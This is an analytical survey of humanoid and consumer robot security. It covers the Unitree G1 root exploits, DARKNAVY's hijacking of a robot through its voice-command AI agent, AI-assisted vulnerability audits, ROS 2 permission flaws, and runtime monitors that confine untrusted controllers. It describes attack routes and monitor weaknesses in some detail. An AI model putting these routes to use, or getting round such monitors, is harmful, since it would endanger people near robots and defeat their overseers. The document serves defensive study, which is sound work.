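In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, the result of about three months' work on the Unitree G1 robot. He found two routes to root access, one through the robot's network and one that began over Bluetooth. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists the education version of the robot, with firmware up to 1.5.2, as affected.

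The network route went through the robot's chatbot. An attacker could upload a document for the chatbot to use, and because the program that stored it did not restrict where the file went, the attacker could place it in a folder from which another service ran scripts as root. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that the messages controlling these services needed no authentication and that every program on the robot could read one of its secret keys. This violated the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. The chatbot needed a folder for its documents, and a sandbox that confined it to that folder would have stopped the attack.

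The Bluetooth attack exploited one missing check in an otherwise reasonable design. By this time each G1 appears to have had its own key for the wireless links. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how a nearby device could request that key from the robot in encrypted form without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for any logged-in user, including someone with a free account, without checking whether the account belonged to the robot's owner.

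The decrypted key gave access to both the Bluetooth functions and the remote-control link. Laflamme could then use a flaw in the Wi-Fi setup to make the robot join a network he controlled, and a memory error in its Bluetooth software to run commands as root. The robot's operating system loads programs at random places in memory to make such errors hard to exploit, but he adapted the chatbot flaw to reveal where the program was. Strangers had got in with secrets shared by all robots in 2025, whereas the 2026 access was possible because a server gave out individual robots' secrets to anyone who requested them.

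Laflamme inferred from the level of access that an attacker with root could, for example, spy through the camera or disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). He did test whether the attack spreads, using two robots in the same room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that an infected G1 can infect the next one in range "and so on indefinitely", but a test with two robots can show only the first step. In a worm, the copy on the second robot must also be able to infect a third. The experimental AI worm in Toronto spread this way for up to seven generations.

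Unitree repaired the cloud service first. Between 1 July and 6 August, about two months after Laflamme's report, it added a check that the account requesting a key belonged to the robot's owner. Unitree paid Laflamme 5,000 dollars, and he called the collaboration close to ideal, a clear contrast with the year before. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Unitree had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, which may be one reason for the change.

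A change on a server protects every robot at once, including those whose owners never install updates. It probably also stops a worm that uses the Bluetooth route from spreading to other owners' robots, because each new victim's key had to come from Unitree's service. But someone who steals the account a whole fleet is registered to could presumably still get every robot's key, and a key that an attacker collected before July should still work unless Unitree has replaced it.

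The flaws in the robot itself take longer to fix. At the end of August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that the G1 still accepted Bluetooth commands without pairing and had the memory error. Nobody had been able to confirm a firmware version that fixed either flaw, so owners did not know which update to wait for.

### The DARKNAVY demonstrations

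At the hacking contest GEEKCon in Shanghai in late 2025, members of the security company DARKNAVY showed on stage that an attack could spread from one humanoid robot to another. They took over an Internet-connected Unitree humanoid by talking to it, exploiting a flaw in the AI agent that interprets its voice commands, and then used it to attack a second robot that was not connected to the Internet. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that the second robot was taken over in less than three minutes, and that a hacked robot walked up to a dummy and punched it on command.

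The demonstration matters for containment because being offline did not protect the second robot. Public accounts are second-hand and vague about how the attack reached it. Fanatical Futurist names NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which normally works over a few centimetres. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only short-range wireless signals. Bluetooth would fit the other findings on Unitree robots better than NFC. As with UniBLEed, the reports describe a single transmission and no third robot.

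Physical effects are better documented. Qiao watched a DARKNAVY researcher take control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter and swung its fist. The researchers said that once they have access, they bypass the official controller and send commands to the part of the system that drives the motors. Qiao also reports that the team took an hour to gain control of a four-legged Deep Robotics robot.

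In December 2025 the team presented more of its work in Hamburg. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of their talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao say that the flaw in the AI agent and another in Unitree's cloud service together gave them full control of any Unitree robot connected to the Internet. An attacker with that access wouldn't need a worm to reach many robots. According to heise online's *39C3*, a network of thousands of hijacked robots remained a theoretical possibility.

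Heise online also describes an attack on the G1's hand-held remote control. The radio link had no encryption, and the main obstacle was a two-byte value with 65,536 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers steered a G1 to which they had never had physical access. Unitree replied that it could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware. Existing robots thus had one flaw that Unitree could fix on its own server, others that needed new firmware, and this one, which no update would fix.

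One experiment in the talk used a cheaper version of Unitree's G1, on which software blocks certain complex movements. The researchers spent two weeks reverse-engineering the protected program that enforces the block, then changed it to unlock the movements. They then made the robot punch a dummy hard whenever it heard a code word. They had the robot's firmware to work on, so this was not a remote attack. But it shows that anyone who can alter the main software can remove a limit built into it.

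### An AI tool and three consumer robots

Specialists carried out all these attacks, and some took weeks or months. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026), which shares its main title with the G1 audit, argued that AI has made such expertise unnecessary. The team gave an AI hacking tool called CAI the names of three products and access to the robots, but no technical documents. CAI scanned each robot for ways in and tested them, while human operators guided the work and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud servers. The tests found 38 flaws, 30 of which the team itself rated critical or high in severity.

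| Robot | Flaws | What the team confirmed | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | Root access from the local network; a list of 267 connected mowers on the maker's server and the ability to send them commands | Physical harm from moving other owners' mowers |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton for walking | 12 | Bluetooth connection without pairing; access to owners' email addresses and usage histories | Danger to the wearer, for example from a possible error that reverses a motor setting |
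| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | 16 Bluetooth commands, including movement and motor control; unsigned test data accepted by the update service | Turning off the suction while the robot hangs on a window |

An attack on the lawnmower fleet could start with a debugging service that gave anyone on the local network root access to a mower without a password. Every mower stored the same login for the maker's message server, which still had its default administrator password. An attacker could send commands to all 267 mowers from the server, so any harm would come from the server rather than spread from mower to mower.

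The evidence that AI has reduced the time and skill such attacks require is weaker than the evidence for the flaws. The paper says that finding the flaws would previously have taken months, but it also reports that an independent human team assessed the exoskeleton with similar results in about five hours. It estimates that CAI was three to five times faster than experts, but notes that the durations are approximate and not controlled measurements. CAI also had some human guidance. The study supports the narrower claim that an AI tool with such guidance can find elementary mistakes quickly.

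Most of the authors also have a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that robots need AI-based defences, because they work for Alias Robotics, which developed CAI and a defensive product called Robot Immune System. Another co-author works for IOActive, which sells security assessments of robots and goes further than the paper. According to its article, an attacker can command the exoskeleton's motors from up to 70 metres away. In the paper, that distance refers to the window cleaner and comes from the data sheet of its radio module. These commercial interests don't disprove the flaws, many of which others can check from the detail given, but they are a reason to give more weight to the confirmed results in the table than to the rhetoric around them.

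In their replies, the makers give little sign of fixing the flaws. IOActive quotes Hypershell as saying it "is not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

### From a working attack to a risk

One successful test proves that an attack is possible, which is reason enough for a maker to fix the vulnerability, but estimating how fast a worm would spread requires much more evidence. Suppose Laflamme's attack passed from one G1 to the other at the first attempt. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent. If an infected robot came within range of six vulnerable ones before it was isolated, R, the average number of robots it infects, could be anything from 0.15 to 6, so the outbreak might die out at once or infect most of the fleet. Repeating the test a few dozen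 times, at realistic distances and with moving robots, would narrow this range considerably. VulnCheck rates the complexity of the Bluetooth attack as high, which suggests that it may not work every time.

Laboratory work also doesn't show whether criminals use these flaws. Despite its title, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Vulnerabilities* reports that only independent security researchers were known to have used the two UniBLEed flaws. Until recently, few humanoids were in places where an attacker would have a motive to hijack them, but that is changing as they move into workplaces. In 2025 Makris was already worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire were testing.

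The choice of robots also limits the conclusions. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A laboratory can more easily justify buying and possibly breaking a G1 than a machine that costs several times as much. The DARKNAVY team contrasted Unitree with Boston Dynamics, which has presented a detailed security concept for its four-legged Spot, but such a concept doesn't show how the robot would perform in a test. Researchers who fail to break into a robot also have less to publish, so successful attacks are probably over-represented.

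Nearly all the successful attacks exploited the lack of a well-known precaution, such as individual keys, a password or a check on who owns the robot, so they are poor evidence about a robot that has all of these. A few barriers did hold, such as the server that refused the AI agent's anonymous login. These cases suggest that ordinary precautions have some effect, but none of the studies set out to measure how much.

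## Tests of sandboxes and access controls

In several of the laboratory attacks, including UniPwn, a flaw in one program let the attacker take control of the whole robot. A sandbox should confine the damage to the flawed program. How well it works depends mostly on what that program still shares with other programs.

### From user accounts to separate computers

The simplest barrier uses ordinary process permissions. The kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, gives each running program its own memory and checks the program's user account before letting it open a file or device. Moulard and colleagues advise running a robot's components under different accounts. The navigation program then can't open the port to the motors or read another program's secret keys. If every program runs under the same account, which is convenient during development, these checks provide very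 little protection.

A container adds a restricted view of the machine. A program inside it sees only its own files and the devices that the installer has passed in, and the kernel can refuse some kinds of request. But the program still shares that kernel with every other program. Nemati (2017) argues in *Secure System Virtualization*, a doctoral thesis from Stockholm, that mainstream kernels are prone to flaws because they are large and monolithic. Access-control extensions such as SELinux don't solve this, because an attacker who compromises the kernel also compromises the extension.

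Each virtual machine runs a group of programs on its own kernel. A layer beneath the kernels, called a hypervisor, divides memory, processor time and devices among the virtual machines. An attacker who breaks one kernel needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates hardware, to reach the other virtual machines.

A separation kernel reduces this bottom layer to the minimum. It divides the computer into partitions that can communicate only through channels the designer has allowed, so one machine behaves like several joined by known cables. Nemati explains that such a kernel can be small enough for a mathematical proof that it keeps the partitions apart, which is close to what Anderson's panel wanted from a reference monitor.

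| Isolation | What programs still share | What a flaw in the shared part gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user accounts | Kernel, file system, network, processor | Root access, and so every program and the motors |
| Container | Kernel, processor, any device passed in | The same, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, imitated devices, processor | Every virtual machine on the computer |
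| Separation kernel | A small kernel, processor caches, permitted channels | Every partition, if the flaw is in the kernel; secrets, if it is in the caches |
| Separate computers | The link between them, often the power supply | Whatever the receiving program does with a malformed message |

This order assumes competent installation. An installer who gives a container full administrative rights to get a sensor working removes most of the protection the container provides.

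The caches in the table are small, fast memories that hold recently used data for all partitions. Nemati describes an attack that crosses the boundary between partitions by measuring cache effects. It worked even against software with a proof of isolation, because the proof was for a computer without caches. A stolen signing key would be particularly useful on a robot, since the attacker could send commands in another program's name. The thesis offers countermeasures and a way to include caches in the proof, but only for single-core processors, and a robot's main computer usually has several cores.

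DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested partitions in flight in its HACMS programme. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that attackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter in 2013 and could have crashed or diverted it. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, a small kernel with a proof of correctness. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance device attacked the rebuilt computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still flew safely.

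The comparison with 2013 is good evidence that the redesign helped. But it doesn't separate the kernel's effect from that of the new architecture around it, and it covers only one aircraft, which specialists had rebuilt.

### Identities, permission files and encrypted topics

Isolated programs still have to exchange messages, and the channels between them need rules. ROS 2 leaves this to its communication layer, an industry standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). By default, any program that can reach the network may join and publish on any topic. An owner who wants access control has to switch it on and supply the necessary files, which the tools described by Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, can generate. The process has five steps:

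1. The owner creates two secret signing keys, one for identities and one for permissions. Every program receives the public halves, with which it can check signatures but not make them.
2. Each program gets its own pair of keys and a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to, for example, the navigation program.
3. The owner writes and signs a permission file for each program, listing the topics on which it may publish and those it may read. A signed governance file sets rules for the whole network, for instance that no unidentified program may join.
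4. When two programs first connect, each proves its identity by answering a challenge that only the holder of the right private key can answer. They check each other's permissions and agree on a shared secret.
5. From then on they encrypt their messages, in a way that also reveals tampering. A program without permission to read a topic does not receive the key to it.

The order of rules in a permission file can matter. White, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems*, explain that DDS applies the first matching rule in the list. If a rule allowing every topic under "wheels" comes before a ban on "wheels/command", the ban has no effect. Their own policy language avoids this problem by letting a ban override any permission and putting the bans first when it generates the file. It also denies whatever the owner has not explicitly allowed.

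White and colleagues also found a flaw in how an early release of ROS 2 translated topic names for DDS. The release split each name into two parts and checked the parts separately, so a rule that allowed a program to publish on "camera/command" and "wheels/status" also allowed it to publish on "wheels/command". The next release translated the names more directly.

Writing such files by hand for dozens of programs is tedious, so the SROS2 tools can observe a running robot and generate permissions from what its programs do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried this on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, running Nav2. The tools take a snapshot of the connections, which easily misses brief requests. The developer then has to restart the robot with the permissions enforced, see what fails, and add the missing entries, often several times. The tools also can't distinguish needed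 access from unwanted access, so if a malicious program is publishing on cmd_vel when the developer takes the snapshot, the generated file will permit that.

The case study showed that the tools can produce a working policy for a realistic navigation system, but it included no attacks. Developers still had to find a secure way to put keys on the robots and replace them later. In an earlier survey cited in the paper, 73 per cent of respondents from the ROS community thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26 per cent had invested anything.

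### A permission table for the delivery robot

For the delivery robot with the purchased navigation program, the main permissions could look like this. A dash means no access.

| Program | Laser scans | Requested velocity | Smoothed velocity | cmd_vel | Motor driver's port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation program | read | publish | – | – | – |
| Velocity smoother | – | read | publish | – | – |
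| Collision Monitor | read | – | read | publish | – |
| Motion controller | – | – | – | read | open |

The navigation program can request a velocity but cannot command the motors directly. ROS 2 enforces the permissions for the four kinds of message, and the operating system protects the port. Each protection depends on the other. If the navigation program could open the port, it could drive the wheels without sending a ROS message. If it could read Collision Monitor's private key from the disk, it could publish on cmd_vel as Collision Monitor.

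The programs must also run as separate processes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that ROS 2 programs combined into one process share one set of permissions. Developers combine programs to save computing time, and Nav2's planning programs are closely connected, so the researchers suggest giving the planning software its own process and permissions. An installer who put Collision Monitor into the same process as the navigation program would give both the same permissions, in effect merging their rows in the table.

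A permitted command can still do harm at the wrong moment. Suppose a robot is waiting at a kerb and its navigation program requests a speed of 1 metre per second. The request comes from the right program on the right topic, and the speed is normal. Collision Monitor finds nothing in its stop zone and passes the command on. Two seconds later the robot is 2 metres into the road, and a car travelling at 50 km/h is 28 metres closer.

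According to White and colleagues, DDS rules can match a topic's name, a subdivision of the network or a tag, and each set of permissions is valid only between specified dates. The rules do not cover speed, place or traffic.

### Flaws in secured ROS 2

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, examined whether ROS 2 enforces its permissions when the owner has configured everything correctly. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled one robot in a group run from a central control station.

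ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to check exhaustively. Researchers selected 23 key functions from the parts that handle communication and built a formal model of how they interact. They then used a program called a model checker to search the model for sequences of events that break any of six requirements, including the requirement that a robot publish only where the owner's rules allow it. The search found violations that they traced to four flaws in the real software.

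Two of the flaws let a robot keep permissions that the owner has withdrawn. An old permission file still carries a valid signature, so the attacker can save a copy and load it instead of the new one, much as a rollback attack reinstalls an old version of signed software. The attacker can also avoid restarting the affected program, because ROS 2 reads the permissions only when a program sets up its connection.

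The other two flaws leaked information. By default, ROS 2 signed certain messages without encrypting them, revealing which programs were publishing and reading what. Permission files were in plain text, and in most of the official example projects they also listed what other programs could do. Developers who copied the examples passed this information on to every robot.

The team tested the attacks in simulation and on physical robots, using four sets of software from Amazon and Open Robotics, which maintains ROS 2. According to the project's web page, *secure sros2*, they repeated each attack 100 times. A single malicious robot could shut down the whole system, mislead other robots into crashing, or steal private data.

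Withdrawing permissions matters most during an outbreak, when an operator who relies on ROS 2 would use it to isolate an infected robot. If the robot can keep using its old permissions, the isolation fails and R does not change. However, the flaws did not give robots permissions they had never held, so a permissions table that is strict from the start still limits the damage.

The repair was partial. The project page records that the ROS 2 developers added certificate revocation to their development version in July 2022 and planned to include it in the next stable release. Deng and colleagues, however, describe only instructions for revoking certificates by hand, with no complete automatic solution yet. Patches for the unencrypted messages already existed, but the developers had not merged them into the main version when the paper appeared. Deng and colleagues propose that senders encrypt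 each message so that only currently authorised robots can decrypt it. Keeping an old file or avoiding a restart would then no longer help an infected robot read messages.

Their method confirms the four flaws but cannot rule out others. It also left out errors inside individual functions, such as the unchecked input that UniPwn exploited. A later report, Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450*, describes a flaw in the permission system of a newer ROS 2 release that supposedly lets attackers run their own code, but notes that several third parties see no reasonable evidence for the flaw.

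### Rules about what permitted programs do

If permissions can't distinguish a good velocity from a bad one, another program has to compare the messages. Xu, Zhang and Bao built and tested such a system, RTron, for the original ROS (*Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps*, 2021).

Researchers first showed that malicious packages were a realistic threat. They wrote two tools that appeared to monitor and control a robot's movement, hid malicious code in them, and uploaded them to the public ROS package index, which did not check them for security. Then they downloaded the tools as any developer might and installed them on a TurtleBot3. As the robot drove straight down a corridor, one tool kept publishing "turn right" on the shared velocity topic until the robot crashed. The other changed the destination to a place with poor Wi-Fi, where the robot lost contact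 with the server that did part of its computing, and stopped.

RTron looks for places where programs can interfere with each other in this way and inserts a small coordinating program at each. Some select which of several competing commands the robot carries out. Another lowers the top speed when image recognition falls behind, and another blocks actions that break a rule set by the user, such as vacuuming while somebody is asleep. In the corridor, RTron gave the navigation program priority over the malicious tool, and the robot drove on normally. In the second case, it blocked the false destination.

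The team also ran RTron on 110 open-source robot applications and on four larger ones, including the self-driving systems Apollo and Autoware. In the larger four, it flagged 198 risky interactions, which are places where a malicious program could interfere, not actual attacks. RTron finds some of them by searching topic names for words such as "detect" or "face", so a malicious developer could avoid notice by choosing other names.

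The corridor test also depended on knowing which program to trust, because priorities only help if someone assigns them correctly. The malicious tool presented itself as a safety controller, and Xu and colleagues recommend giving safety controllers the highest priority because they protect the user. A developer who followed that advice would have given the attacker control of the wheels.

RTron can also make a robot's software much larger. One of the four applications, for a small self-driving race robot, had 25 programs and needed 29 more for coordination and monitoring. Each added program is simple, but together they amount to far more software than a single small checker. They also need separate protection, because RTron relies on the operating system to keep malicious programs from tampering with others.

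### Delays and control deadlines

Xu and colleagues measured the delay these checks add. Ten coordinating programs in a row added about 5 milliseconds between sensing and action, or half a millisecond each. They compared this with the 100 milliseconds that industry guidance allows a self-driving car to process a traffic situation. A delivery robot at its top speed of 13 mph moves only 3 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters. In a legged robot that corrects its balance 1,000 times a second, the same delay lasts five cycles. Such checks therefore belong in the layer above the balancing loop, where the robot chooses its direction and speed.

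The time needed to encrypt a message depends mainly on its size. A basic ROS 2 velocity message holds six 8-byte numbers. A processor that encrypts 200 megabytes a second would need about a quarter of a microsecond for these 48 bytes, plus some fixed overhead per message. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels would take 4.6 milliseconds, and at 30 images a second encryption would keep one processor core busy 14 per cent of the time. These figures are calculated from an assumed speed, but they suggest that encrypting motor commands takes very little processor time and that encrypting video takes much more.

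One compromise is to protect commands fully but sign the video without encrypting it, or leave the video unprotected inside the robot. However, the SROS2 tools make it difficult to set encryption and authentication separately, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list as a weakness. An owner who finds that encrypted video slows the robot down may be tempted to switch off security for everything.

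Some of the overhead arises only when programs connect. White and colleagues suggest shortening permission files because programs have to send them each time they connect. Shorter files would help a robot that loses its radio link and has to reconnect while moving, but would make no difference to one that connects once in the morning.

A container adds little to the time a calculation takes, because the program still runs directly on the shared kernel. A virtual machine may have to wait for its turn on the processor. If the hypervisor gives the motion controller 2 milliseconds in every 10, a command that arrives just after its turn waits 8 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable for wheels, but a balancing loop that runs every millisecond would miss eight cycles. Reserving a processor core for the controller removes most of the wait but leaves the core idle much of the time. The designer can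 also put the fast loop on its own small computer next to the motors, which provides the strongest isolation and avoids the wait for a shared processor.

Average delays are a poor guide to whether a robot will keep its balance. At 1,000 control cycles a second, a delay that affects one cycle in 10,000 occurs every ten seconds on average, and a single delay at the wrong moment may make the robot fall. A useful test would measure the longest delay over many hours, with the processor fully loaded and the security features switched on.

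### Downloaded apps

In 2011, Finnicum and King's *Building Secure Robot Applications* predicted app stores for robots and explained why the permissions used on phones would not be enough. Their example is an app that makes a robot behave like a Labrador and fetch a tennis ball. It requests access to the camera, the wheels, the arm and, so that it can bark, the loudspeaker. It doesn't request internet access, so the owner feels safe. The app uses the camera to read the owner's credit card number, waits until nobody is home, then makes the robot pick up the telephone and reads the number out.

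Every permission in this example is reasonable by itself. Finnicum and King therefore propose rules about people, places and actions instead of devices. Under such rules, the app could locate tennis balls, recognise its user without learning the user's identity, move to the ball or the user, and speak only when the user is present. Their own robot, built from a vacuum cleaner base, a small laptop and a depth camera, already supported part of this scheme. An app for fetching coffee received only a pseudonym for the customer and could send the robot to that person without learning their location.

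The rules are difficult to enforce. To apply the rule about speaking, the robot has to recognise its user, so the protection depends partly on its vision software. Finnicum and King acknowledge that such software gives only probable identifications and that researchers had hardly tested it against people who try to impersonate a user. A photograph held in front of the camera might fool it. A robot with an arm can also interfere with its own protection, for example by reconnecting a sensor that its owner had deliberately unplugged. The proposal is a position paper and reports no test of the rules against a malicious app.

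Systems in use today mostly control access to devices. Ubuntu Core, a version of Ubuntu Linux for robots and other appliances, runs every application in a sandbox. According to *Hardening your robot*, a guide from its developer, Canonical, the sandbox restricts access to files, network connections, serial ports and other hardware, as well as requests to the kernel. An application gets access to each of these through an interface, which is roughly a named permission. Some interfaces, such as the one for a user's home folder, have to be connected by hand, but a company with its own app store can define the connections for its apps in advance.

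Bluetooth is off by default in Ubuntu Core, and an owner who wants it has to install it separately and connect its interfaces. On a robot that doesn't need Bluetooth, this would have blocked the route that UniPwn used. Ubuntu Core also contains less software that could have flaws. Ubuntu counts 260 packages in version 22, compared with 1,793 in the desktop system. This is the maker's own description, not a test by attackers. All the sandboxes also still rely on one shared Linux kernel.

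The interfaces are also fairly coarse. An application allowed to use the serial port to the motor board can send any command the board accepts. ROS 2 programs usually communicate through the ordinary network software, so an app that needs ROS may also be able to contact the internet unless the owner adds a firewall. The owner of a delivery robot would therefore want both Ubuntu Core, to restrict access to ports and files, and ROS 2 access control, to restrict access to topics.

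Two apps that each look harmless can also combine their permissions. For example, an app that can use the camera but not the internet can pass its pictures to an app that has internet access but no camera access. *Decentralized Information Flow Control for ROS2* presents Picaros, a system that addresses this kind of problem by attaching the rules to the data. Picaros encrypts messages so that only programs with the right attributes can decrypt them, and it needs no central server to decide who may read what.

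Finnicum and King's question has become practical now that OpenMind and LimX have opened their stores. The skill that LimX's robot used to pick up a glass of water needs a camera and an arm, and a user could grant it access to both on a phone-style permission screen. The same two permissions would let the skill pick up a knife. A rule that let it grasp only the object its user had asked for would be much safer, but the robot would have to identify both the object and the person asking reliably.

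## Tests of independent limits on motion

A cap on how fast or how hard a robot's arm can move doesn't depend on the robot's vision software, as rules about which objects it may grasp do. Engineers can therefore let software they don't trust run the robot, as long as a separate mechanism limits the robot's speed, force, position or energy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller provides the skill, and a trusted monitor controls whether its commands reach the motors.

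### Hardware stops, safe torque off and safety controllers

The limits that are hardest to tamper with contain no software. A steel stop keeps a joint from turning past a set angle, and a slip clutch gives way above a set force. An attacker on the network can't change them, but the owner can't easily adjust them for a new job either. Holding up a mass takes about 10 newtons per kilogram, so a clutch that slips at 100 newtons at the hand limits the arm to loads of about 10 kg.

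Safe torque off is an electrical limit. A motor driver turns a motor by switching current through its windings in sequence. Safe torque off blocks this switching, so the motor produces no force whatever the main computer commands. It usually uses two separate circuits so that one broken part can't disable it. It doesn't brake the motor, so a wheeled robot coasts, a raised arm drops unless a spring-loaded brake holds it, and a legged robot falls over. Many machines therefore brake under control first and then cut the torque.

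A safety controller triggers these stops. It is typically a small computer with two processors that check each other, and it reads the emergency button, the bumpers, a laser scanner and the wheel-speed sensors. Its program is short and rarely changes. It can also enforce a speed limit by triggering a stop whenever the wheels turn too fast.

One way to choose that limit is by kinetic energy. The 50 kg robot in Sabouri's example carries 225 joules at 3 m/s, which Sabouri compares to a 15 kg mass dropped from 1.5 metres. At 0.5 m/s the same robot carries about 6 joules, equivalent to dropping that mass from 4 centimetres. The limit has to account for mass, since a 500 kg wheeled robot at 0.5 m/s still carries about 63 joules. An energy limit also doesn't stop a robot from slowly pressing someone against a wall, because the robot has hardly any kinetic energy as it pushes. Preventing that requires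 a limit on force, for example by capping the motor current.

Another way is by stopping distance. Suppose a robot has 1 metre of clear space ahead, brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 0.1 seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes. At a speed v it covers 0.1v metres before braking starts and v²/4 metres while braking, so it stops in time if

0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 1

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 1.8 m/s. The ceiling is sensitive to all three assumptions:

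| Clear space | Braking | Delay | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1 m | 1 m/s², as on a slippery surface | 0.1 s | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.2 m/s |

With the same brakes and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a delivery robot at 13 mph needs 9 metres to stop.

### Simplex and control barrier functions

A safety controller that only stops the robot is of little use to a drone, and it makes a ground robot stop more often than necessary. Runtime assurance replaces the plain stop with a second, trusted way of controlling the machine. The best-known design is Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. On the delivery robot it would work like this:

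1. The advanced controller, here the purchased navigation program, proposes a command.
2. A decision module reads the robot's position and speed and works out where the robot could be by the time the module can next intervene.
3. If a simple, verified controller could still keep the robot safe from all of those states, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and brakes or steers away.
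5. Once the robot is well inside the safe region, the advanced controller gets control back.

The design requires no proof about the navigation program, but it depends on knowing the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. If that controller only brakes in a straight line and there is 1 metre of clear space, the robot can recover only from speeds below 1.8 m/s. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the robot leaves this set, because afterwards even a perfect simple controller can't prevent the collision.

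A robot that never leaves its simple controller is safe but slow, so it needs a way to hand control back to the main controller. The threshold for handing control back is stricter than the one for taking it away, because otherwise the two controllers would alternate rapidly. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) noted that earlier versions of Simplex often had no principled rule for returning control.

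A control barrier function adjusts commands instead of switching controllers. The designer defines a safety margin h, for instance the distance to an obstacle minus the gap that the robot must always keep. A filter then allows only commands for which

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 1 metre may shrink by at most 1 m/s, a margin of 20 centimetres by at most 0.2 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. It follows that h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), its starting value multiplied by a factor that shrinks but stays positive. If the navigation program requests 1.5 m/s straight at an obstacle with 1 metre of margin left, the filter passes on 1 m/s, the nearest permitted speed.

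That is well below the 1.8 m/s from the braking calculation. A larger α would allow more speed but require harder braking, because a robot that follows the limit exactly slows down at α times its speed. With α = 3, the filter would allow 3 m/s at 1 metre, and the robot would then have to brake at 9 m/s², which its brakes can't do. Including the braking distance in h recovers most of the lost speed but makes h harder to construct.

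*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists further difficulties with the filter. On robots with complicated dynamics, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle and is not guaranteed to finish in time. Several constraints together may leave no permitted command. Near the edge of the safe set, the correction can also switch on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators. Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex for these reasons.

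### Tests on drones, a rover and a delivery robot

SOTER, a programming framework, generates the decision module automatically. Desai and colleagues used it for a drone that patrols a model city, with ordinary third-party flight software as the advanced controller. With only the advanced controller, the drone flew a four-point course in 10 seconds on average but could overshoot into obstacles. It took 24 seconds with only the simple controller and 14 seconds with the two combined.

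The team then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The simple controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the advanced controller was in charge for more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times because, although the decision module had switched correctly, the operating system hadn't run the simple controller soon enough. It isn't clear whether the 109 takeovers include these crashes, so between about a quarter and a third of the emergencies ended in a crash. Desai and colleagues expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent this, but did not test it. The conditions were also easy, with no wind and only stationary obstacles that were on the drone's map.

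Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, focused more on isolation and timing. They used a hypervisor to divide one small computer into two virtual machines. One had the camera and the internet connection, and ran a neural network that steered a wheeled rover along a corridor. The other had the laser scanner, the connection to the motors and the safety monitor. As a wall or obstacle got closer, the monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped it, each at a set distance.

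When the team commanded the rover to drive straight at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which normally stayed below 1 m/s. The rover wove from side to side and the monitor repeatedly cut its speed, but the rover reached the end of the corridor without hitting anything.

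The attack was mild, and the team concede that it might not count as a proper cyber-attack. A determined attacker would look for the weakest limit, which here was at the sides. The team had set the side distances short because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and longer distances would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe partly because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s, an assumption that the attack broke. A sharp turn into the wall at 3 m/s would have been a harder test.

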